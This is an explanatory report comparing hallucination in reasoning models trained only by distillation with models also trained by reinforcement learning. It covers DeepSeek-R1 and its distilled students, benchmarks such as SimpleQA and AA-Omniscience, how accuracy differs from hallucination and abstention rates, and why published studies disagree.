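# Hallucination in reasoning models trained only by distillation, compared with those also trained by reinforcement learning

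## How the two kinds of model are made and how hallucination is counted

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own, mostly for mathematics and programming. People also ask these models ordinary questions about the world, and in their answers the models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make false statements that sound plausible.

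Developers train reasoning models by distillation, reinforcement learning (RL), or both. In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes reasoning traces and a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce them. In RL, a model writes its own answers and training makes those that score well more likely. Distillation is much cheaper, and many released reasoning models are trained by distillation alone. It is unsettled whether these models state more falsehoods than models also trained by RL. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up the question in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* after DeepSeek reported better factual accuracy from reasoning training and OpenAI reported more hallucination.

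### Imitation and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights so that these probabilities favour a given text. In distillation that text comes from the teacher. If *x* is a question and *y*₁ … *y*_T are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, the training procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss

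$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the student's weights. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher wrote. The student writes nothing of its own during this training, so its own mistakes never come up for correction. A false sentence in the teacher's trace pulls on the weights in the same way as a true one.

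In RL the model writes the text and a program scores the result. DeepSeek's method, as DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes it, has the model write 16 answers to each question. An answer that matches the reference answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. (A separate reward covers the format of the response.) The procedure then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

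$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the correctness reward gives no signal.

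RL penalizes the model's wrong answers, which SFT cannot do because the model generates no answers during that training. But the correctness reward is coarse because it depends only on the final answer. If a trace contains a false claim but ends with the right result, RL makes the whole trace more likely, including the false claim. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, because it doesn't match the reference answer.

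### DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

There are three training routes in use, and DeepSeek's R1 family has a released model for each.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an *RL-only* model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of RL on its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on any traces. The resulting model was strong at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

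DeepSeek-R1 is an *SFT+RL* model. DeepSeek began with a "cold start", an SFT stage on a few thousand cleaned-up traces, and followed it with RL on reasoning problems. DeepSeek then used the resulting checkpoint to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on that set, and finished with a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. In the last 400 steps, separate reward models also scored answers to general queries for helpfulness and harmlessness, so R1's RL rewarded more than correctness.

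The *distillation-only* models, which Yao and colleagues call "SFT-only", are six student models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a typical one. DeepSeek built four of them on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two on Meta's Llama models, and fine-tuned each for two to three passes over the same 800,000 examples. It left out RL to show what distillation could do alone, while noting that RL "could substantially boost model performance". The label describes only DeepSeek's own training, since the 70-billion-parameter student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

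The table below shows the make-up of the training examples, which matters for the rest of the report. The first, second and fourth columns come from DeepSeek's paper, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
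| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | | 5,355 | |

About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning traces, which DeepSeek generated with the checkpoint from the end of R1's first RL stage, not the finished R1. It sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. The students therefore imitated hundreds of thousands of long traces that all reach a correct answer, and none of these traces ends with the model admitting that it doesn't know.

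The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. DeepSeek reused some of these from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning chat model. The breakdown doesn't count factual questions separately. It includes them in a general category that makes up 22 percent of the examples but only about 6 percent of the text, because general answers are short and mathematical traces are long. DeepSeek tested the student models on mathematics, science and programming, so measurements of their factual recall come from other researchers.

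Comparing R1 with one of its students is a weak test of the effect of RL, because R1 is about twenty times the size of the 32-billion-parameter student and was built from a different base model. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, makes the general point that labels such as "RL-only" and "SFT+RL" refer to recipes rather than single causes, since data, rewards and optimisation often change together.

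### Recall tests: SimpleQA and TriviaQA

"Hallucination" covers two faults that need different tests. Yu and colleagues separate factuality (whether a claim is true) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it). A model that summarises a contract and adds a true fact from elsewhere is factual but unfaithful. FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, it supplies up to 32,000 tokens of medical, legal, financial or other text, and three judge models assess whether a long answer stays within that text. A recall test supplies no document, so the model must answer from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights. Comparisons of distilled and RL-trained models rely mostly on recall tests, and a poor recall score does not show that a model would misreport a document it was given.

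The main recall test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that should not change over time. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Two people answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if their answers agreed. The writer of each question also checked four responses from OpenAI models and could proceed only if at least one was wrong. Because the questions are obscure and were picked to trip up language models, everyday error rates should be lower than those on SimpleQA.

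A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored against Argentina, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because it includes a wrong name. "I don't know" and a suggestion to search the internet both count as not attempted, and this report treats them as abstentions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimated that around 3 percent of the questions were flawed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found enough wrong labels, repeated questions and uneven coverage of topics to justify a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, so small differences in scores on the original SimpleQA deserve little weight.

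*TriviaQA* is older and easier. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it to test reading comprehension, pairing 95,956 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites ("Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?") with web pages and Wikipedia articles. Yao and colleagues withheld the documents to test recall instead, and used the 17,944 questions in the validation set. They also replaced exact-match scoring with a judge model, because exact matching rejects correct aliases, such as "Brunei" when the reference answer is "Abode of Peace".

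Yao and colleagues report only accuracy on both benchmarks. Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, which is a serious limitation for a study of hallucination.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate*, as used here, is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. The *abstention rate* is the share that it declines to answer, and the three add up to 100 percent. Accuracy cannot stand in for the hallucination rate, because two models with the same accuracy can have different hallucination rates if one abstains more often.

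| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | 40 | 92 |
| Declined | 54 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 6% | 7% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 92% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 43% | 99% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 7% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A but hallucinates more than twice as often. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would prefer B. If training turned B into A, they would record a loss of factual ability, even though the number of false statements had fallen by more than half.

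Real models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the company's o4-mini got 24 percent of the questions right, got 75 percent wrong and declined 1 percent. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right, got 26 percent wrong and declined 52 percent. Wei and colleagues found a wider gap in wrong answers between two non-reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini got 90.5 percent of the questions wrong and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got 19.6 percent wrong, though GPT-4o-mini had slightly more right answers.

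Some sources calculate the hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, instead of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a recall benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent for GPT-5. The 81 percent applies to the 61 percent of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly, so it equals about 49 percent of all questions (0.81 × 61). Calculated this way, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has no right one to give, which separates a habit of guessing from a lack of knowledge better than a share of all questions does.

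A low rate does not prove that a model knows the answers under either definition, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, at 1 percent.

Wei and colleagues also use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right. Model A gets 8.2 and model B 7.0. The F-score penalises indiscriminate guessing only mildly, as this narrow gap suggests, and they point out that it can still reward a guess with an even chance of being wrong. As an alternative, they suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, A scores −34 and B −85.

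*Calibration* concerns confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 70 percent. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, ask a model for a confidence with each answer, sort the *n* answers into 10 bins by that confidence, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

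where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) the fraction of them that are right and conf(*B*ₘ) their average stated confidence. If model B claimed 90 percent confidence on each of its 99 attempts, all of them would fall into one bin with an accuracy of 7 percent, and its ECE would be about 0.83. If it claimed 7 percent every time, its ECE would be close to zero, and it would still have given 92 wrong answers.

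On factual benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues compute expected calibration error (ECE) only over attempted questions, so abstentions are excluded. A model can therefore become better calibrated on the questions it answers even as it stops declining questions it should decline.

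## Comparisons of released models

The easiest way to look for an effect of training is to compare each released reasoning model with a non-reasoning relative. This requires only questions and a grader, but it cannot separate the effect of choosing distillation or RL from the effects of a developer's other decisions. Two studies from 2025 used this approach, and their results conflicted for models trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL.

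### Twelve pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Yao and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models: four SFT+RL, three RL-only and five distilled. They paired each with a non-reasoning counterpart, where possible the model the developer had started from. Every model received the same three worked examples and then answered the questions from memory. Qwen3-32B, one of the twelve, graded the answers.

In the table below, the figure before each arrow is the counterpart's accuracy in percent, and the figure after it is the reasoning model's. A "base" model has only learned to continue text, while a "chat" model has also been trained to follow instructions.

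| Training | Counterpart | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+RL | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT+RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-9B (chat) | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-32B-Base (base) | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL-only | MiMo-7B-Base (base) | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
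| RL-only | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL-only | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distilled | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distilled | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distilled | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distilled | Llama-3.3-70B (see below) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
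| Distilled | Qwen3-14B-Base (base) | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four SFT+RL models gained accuracy on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The RL-only models did worst. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its base model's accuracy and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points, though DeepMath-Zero gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA.

Yao and colleagues conclude that distillation alone also harms factuality, because the average of the two benchmark scores fell for all five distilled models. The size of the fall varies widely. R1-Distill-Llama-8B dropped from 35.2 to 25.6, but Qwen3-14B only from 34.2 to 33.8. The mean fall is 3.3 points, or 1.7 without the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only two of the five, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lost accuracy on both benchmarks. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe most of the RL-only and distilled pairs as declining on both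 tasks, but in these tables four of the eight did.

Some of the changes are too small to interpret. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the difference between two models scoring around 9 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 points. GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 0.6 points, which is about one standard error. The SFT+RL gains on TriviaQA, which has four times as many questions, are much larger than chance would explain, as are most of the distilled models' losses.

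DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B, but the first was trained only by RL and the second only by distillation. The distilled model lost less of the base model's accuracy on both benchmarks. None of the SFT+RL models shared a base with a distilled model, so the study has no equivalent comparison of distillation alone with SFT+RL, the comparison most relevant to this report.

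### Accuracy without abstentions

Yao and colleagues graded responses with SimpleQA's grading prompt, which sorts each one into correct, incorrect or not attempted, but they published only the share of correct responses.

The missing count of unanswered questions matters less when the loss in accuracy is large. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Llama-8B did not give the right answer to 52.8 percent of the questions, against 36.8 percent for its base model. If the base model attempted every question, the distilled model's hallucination rate must have risen unless it left at least 16 percent of the questions unanswered. That would be surprising in a model whose reasoning traces never ended with "I don't know", though some reasoning models get stuck in loops and reach their token limit before they answer. Qwen3-14B lost an average of only 0.4 points, so a slight increase in abstentions would be enough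 to explain its loss without a rise in hallucination.

In one real case, accuracy and hallucination fell together. In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) compared o1-mini, a small model with RL training, with the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini got 9 percent of questions right and 90 percent wrong, while o1-mini got 7 percent right and 60 percent wrong. This would appear in Yao and colleagues' tables as a loss of two points, although the number of false answers fell by a third.

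A fall in accuracy can also understate the increase in false statements. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test on entities from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were equally accurate, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0 percent and Gemma's was 58.7 percent because Llama declined to answer far more often. If distillation makes a model like Llama stop declining, its false statements will increase by more than its accuracy falls.

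### Mismatched counterparts

The choice of counterpart probably favours the SFT+RL models. A base model given three worked examples tends to continue the pattern and answer every question. A chat model may have learned to decline some questions, which lowers its accuracy and makes it easier to beat. Of the four SFT+RL models, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model. It had the smallest gain of the four on SimpleQA, though its gain on TriviaQA was similar to the others'.

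Yao and colleagues label the counterparts of all five distilled models as base models. This is wrong for at least the 70-billion-parameter model, which was distilled from a chat model's starting weights. That model lost 5 points on SimpleQA, the largest loss among the distilled models, so comparison with a base model cannot explain every loss.

For the Qwen3-32B pair, unlike the others, Yao and colleagues tested the same weights with and without a reasoning trace. The gains of 0.9 and 4.0 points therefore measure the effect of writing out a trace in a finished model. Because both modes had the same training, the gains don't show whether SFT and RL changed the model's knowledge or its tendency to guess. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes.

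Qwen3-14B was not trained by SFT alone. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models, including this one, in two phases. In the first, the student learned to reproduce a teacher's responses, as DeepSeek's students did. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The second phase therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, as RL does. Alibaba found that the two phases together took about a tenth of the computing time of its full training process.

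Qwen3-14B also had the smallest average loss of the five. On-policy distillation may have protected it, but so might a better base model or different data, and a single model is not enough to tell which. The other four distilled models are all DeepSeek's and were trained on the same 800,000 examples, so this study's evidence against distillation is mostly evidence about one dataset.

The SFT+RL models differ from DeepSeek's students in more than their use of RL. After Qwen3-32B's reasoning stages, Alibaba gave it further SFT on general tasks, including question answering, and then a general RL stage with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. Some of those rewards were meant to reduce hallucination when the model answers from retrieved documents. DeepSeek-R1 also went through a final RL stage that covered general queries. A gain in factual accuracy could come from any of this training or,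 in R1's case, from size, since R1 is many times larger than any of its students.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They could not afford to run the training themselves, so they could not control for the original training data, the fine-tuning data or the training schedule, and they call for stricter experiments. (They also analysed the models' traces and calibration, which a later section takes up.)

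### Six pairs with the opposite result

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with chat models and found more hallucination after reasoning training, whether by RL or by distillation. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had gone through large-scale RL. The other four were DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The hallucination rates come from three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 classifies each answer as truthful or not. HalluQA is similar, with 450 questions in Chinese and GPT-4 as the judge. The subset of HaluEval used has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the model must pick the correct one. The hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, and the share of wrong choices on HaluEval.

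The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for the main models in their study, so higher is better.

| Model | Training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT+RL | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
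| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Large-scale RL | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | Large-scale RL | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Li and Ng blame RL, particularly rewards that depend only on the final answer, but their results don't show that RL in particular is the cause. Four of the six reasoning models had no RL of their own, including the two with the steepest falls in the table. OpenAI's o1, which was not among the six pairs, had large-scale RL and beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, though the two may not share a base model.

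The HaluEval scores are hard to interpret as measures of hallucination, because a response with no usable answer counts as a failure even though it isn't a false statement about the world. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50 percent, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6. If it did no worse than chance whenever it made a choice, at most 23 percent of its responses contained a usable one. Li and Ng told the models to put only the answer between special tags, and the most likely explanation is that the distilled models often failed to do so or never finished. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored below chance.

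Formatting does not fully explain R1's errors. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval responses where R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. The most common cause was a mistaken step in the reasoning, followed by a final answer that didn't match R1's correct reasoning. In other responses, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. A small remaining category included incomplete output.

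QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B provide the most useful comparison in the table. They are the same size and both descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so this is a more direct comparison of an RL-trained model with a distilled one than any in Yao and colleagues' tables. QwQ did better by 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, but worse by 3.9 on HaluEval and 3.2 on HalluQA. Neither model is clearly better, because the gaps on TruthfulQA (817 questions) and HalluQA (450 questions) are each within two standard errors, and both models scored far below chance on HaluEval.

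### Why the two studies disagree

In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) present the two studies together and describe the question as debated. The survey shares two authors with Yao and colleagues' paper. Both studies found that DeepSeek's distilled models did worse than their counterparts in most tests, but they disagree about SFT+RL models. The only SFT+RL comparison they share is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. R1 did better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' benchmarks and worse on all three of Li and Ng's.

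The choice of counterpart can't account for this, because both studies compared R1 with the chat version of DeepSeek-V3. The choice may matter for the smaller models, though. In Li and Ng's results, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B did better than the chat version by 1.5 points on TruthfulQA, 9.6 on HaluEval and 7.5 on HalluQA. These differences are larger than most of the changes that Yao and colleagues attribute to reasoning training.

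Sampling temperature is a more plausible cause. Li and Ng ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, and Yao and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models at 0.6. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. A reasoning trace thousands of tokens long has more chances to go wrong than a short chat answer, so a higher temperature could hurt R1 more than V3. Neither study tested this by varying the temperature.

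The benchmarks also measure different things. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall obscure facts, while TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids repeating common false beliefs. A long reasoning trace might help a model recall a name but also lead it to repeat a popular misconception.

The two studies also score refusals differently. In an accuracy score, "I don't know" counts the same as a false answer. In Li and Ng's rate for TruthfulQA, only untruthful answers count against the model, and "I have no comment" is not untruthful. If reasoning training makes a model answer questions that it used to decline, and only some of the new answers are right, its accuracy on SimpleQA would rise and its truthfulness on TruthfulQA would fall. R1's results in both studies would then be correct and have the same cause. Neither study reports R1's abstentions, so this remains a conjecture, but OpenAI has published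 figures that show this pattern in its own models.

### OpenAI's results on PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) gives results for those models and o1, and the earlier o1 system card gives results for GPT-4o and for o1 as first released. In the table, the share of questions with no answer is what remains after subtracting the shares answered rightly and wrongly, and the last column is calculated from the others.

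| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| o1, December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

Compared with the o1 of April 2025, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every hundred. It got 12 of these right and 17 wrong, which raised its accuracy but doubled its hallucination rate. By accuracy alone, o3 would look like the most factual model in the table. OpenAI says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needs more research.

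The smaller o4-mini had less knowledge than o3 and was almost as likely to guess. OpenAI had expected it to do worse, since small models have less knowledge of the world. Models of different sizes can differ in hallucination even when both had RL, so a gap between a large RL-trained model and a small distilled one may not be due to the difference in training.

On SimpleQA, the change from o1 to o3 was smaller. Accuracy rose from 47 to 49 percent and the hallucination rate from 44 to 51 percent, which means that o3 answered almost every question.

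OpenAI describes the whole series as trained with large-scale RL, and none of these models is known to be distillation-only, so the figures cannot show whether distilled models hallucinate more. Hallucination rates range from 16 to 48 percent across the series, so knowing that a model was trained with RL does little to predict its rate. The launch version of o1 hallucinated less than the non-reasoning GPT-4o, while o3 hallucinated slightly more. Two versions of o1, released four months apart, differ by 8 points in accuracy and 12 in the share of questions left unanswered. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to explain any of these differences.

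### Current leaderboards

*AA-Omniscience* is the benchmark best suited to this comparison, because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately and every model is instructed to answer only if confident. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

When the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67 percent.

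Most of this progress seems to come from greater knowledge. An index of 43 with an accuracy of 67 percent implies that Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24 percent of the questions wrong, compared with about 31 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about three-quarters rather than abstaining, against roughly half for the older model. This is weak evidence of a greater tendency to guess, because the questions that a more knowledgeable model still misses may be the ones where a mistake is hardest to notice. Still, a leading model told to abstain when unsure usually gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

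Among open models, too, those that know more do not always hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking were more accurate than smaller models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a chat model from 2024, scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it hallucinated on only 51 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, one of the lowest rates.

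Artificial Analysis ranks models by score, size, cost and release date, but not by training method, so its leaderboards don't directly compare distilled models with RL-trained ones. A direct comparison would require running the benchmark on a distilled model and an RL-trained model of the same family and size, and reporting the wrong answers and abstentions for both.

### An audit of 58 sources

Yu and colleagues asked whether anyone had shown cleanly that better reasoning comes at the cost of factual reliability. For a comparison *j*, they write Δ*R*ⱼ for the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F*ⱼ for the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. A joint adverse effect exists when

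$$\Delta R_j > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F_j < -\delta_F,$$

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that count as meaningful, fixed before the test. The comparison must also isolate one intervention. In a training experiment, both models must start from the same base and differ only in the training choice under study, and both must face the same questions and graders. Finally, the statistical uncertainty must be small enough to rule out chance.

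They applied this criterion to 34 sources from their collection and 24 more they found by further searching. None of the 58 met it, even when they dropped the requirements for thresholds and for reporting uncertainty, so weak statistics are not the main obstacle.

Yao and colleagues' study does not meet the criterion because data, rewards and optimisation vary together across its twelve models, and because it has no separate measure of reasoning ability. Li and Ng measured both reasoning and truthfulness. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but scored 45.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 53.0. R1 was therefore better at reasoning but less truthful, as the criterion requires. However, the two models differ in their complete training processes, so the comparison cannot show whether the drop in truthfulness came from RL, the SFT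 before it or some other difference between the models.

The audit tested for a trade-off between reasoning and factuality, a narrower question than whether distilled models hallucinate more than RL-trained ones. A distilled model that got worse at recalling facts without reasoning any better would not count as showing a trade-off, but it would still be a worse source of facts. Yu and colleagues also stress that the lack of qualifying studies leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

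## The same distilled model before and after reinforcement learning

A stricter comparison is to train one distilled model further with RL and ask the versions from before and after the same questions. Both versions have the same base model, size and teacher traces, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Outside developers have made this comparison possible by applying RL to two of DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI have also published factuality scores for successive checkpoints of their own models.

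### DeepSeek's students after RL on code and mathematics

Zeng and colleagues tested two distilled models before and after RL. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B became DeepCoder-14B-Preview after RL on programming problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B became Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview after RL on mathematics. For comparison, they tested Alibaba's chat models of the same sizes, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The questions came from SimpleQA and from FreshQA, a set of about 600 questions that includes some about recent facts and some with false premises. They graded the answers to both sets with SimpleQA's grading prompt.

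The published figures include accuracy for each benchmark, but only a combined count of abstentions. The last column of the table uses these figures to approximate the combined hallucination rate for both benchmarks.

| Model | Training | SimpleQA accuracy | FreshQA accuracy | Questions declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Chat | 6.0% | 38.3% | 1,136 | 67% |
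| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 5.7% | 32.2% | 102 | 89% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then RL | 5.3% | 32.7% | 103 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 5.3% | 35.2% | 2,492 | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 7.3% | 36.3% | 76 | 88% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distilled, then RL | 6.8% | 36.2% | 63 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 21.4% | 52.4% | 480 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT+RL | 29.7% | 53.5% | 81 | 66% |

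Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly answered about 230 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 211 of the 600 FreshQA questions. Across both sets, it declined to answer 2,492 questions and answered 1,993 incorrectly, or 40 percent of the 4,926 questions.

This calculation assumes that accuracy is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Zeng and colleagues support this assumption by reporting that the 32-billion-parameter chat model was right on 17.4 percent of the questions that it and the reasoning models all attempted. Dividing its 441 right answers by its 2,434 attempts gives a similar figure, 18.1 percent. If accuracy covered only attempted questions, the result could not exceed 13 percent. Assuming that FreshQA has 500 questions would change each rate by only about half a point. Zeng and colleagues also excluded up to 1.5 percent of responses for not following the instructions,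 which adds a similar uncertainty.

RL made almost no difference to either student. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell by less than half a point for both, within one standard error, and the hallucination rate stayed at 88 or 89 percent. The test has almost 5,000 questions, so it would probably have detected a change of more than two points.

The chat models and the distilled models differed far more. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined half of the questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined under 2 percent. The distilled model was two points more accurate on SimpleQA, but it gave more than twice as many wrong answers overall. On questions that both models attempted, they were about equally accurate. The distilled model attempted roughly 2,400 questions that the chat model declined and got only 3.7 percent of them right, so the chat model had mostly declined questions that the distilled model could not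 answer either.

### Whether distillation removes the habit of declining

The chat models had been through their own SFT and RL for general use, which can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. DeepSeek built its 14- and 32-billion-parameter students from base models, which had not had that training. These students may never have learned to decline to answer, in which case distillation did not remove that behavior.

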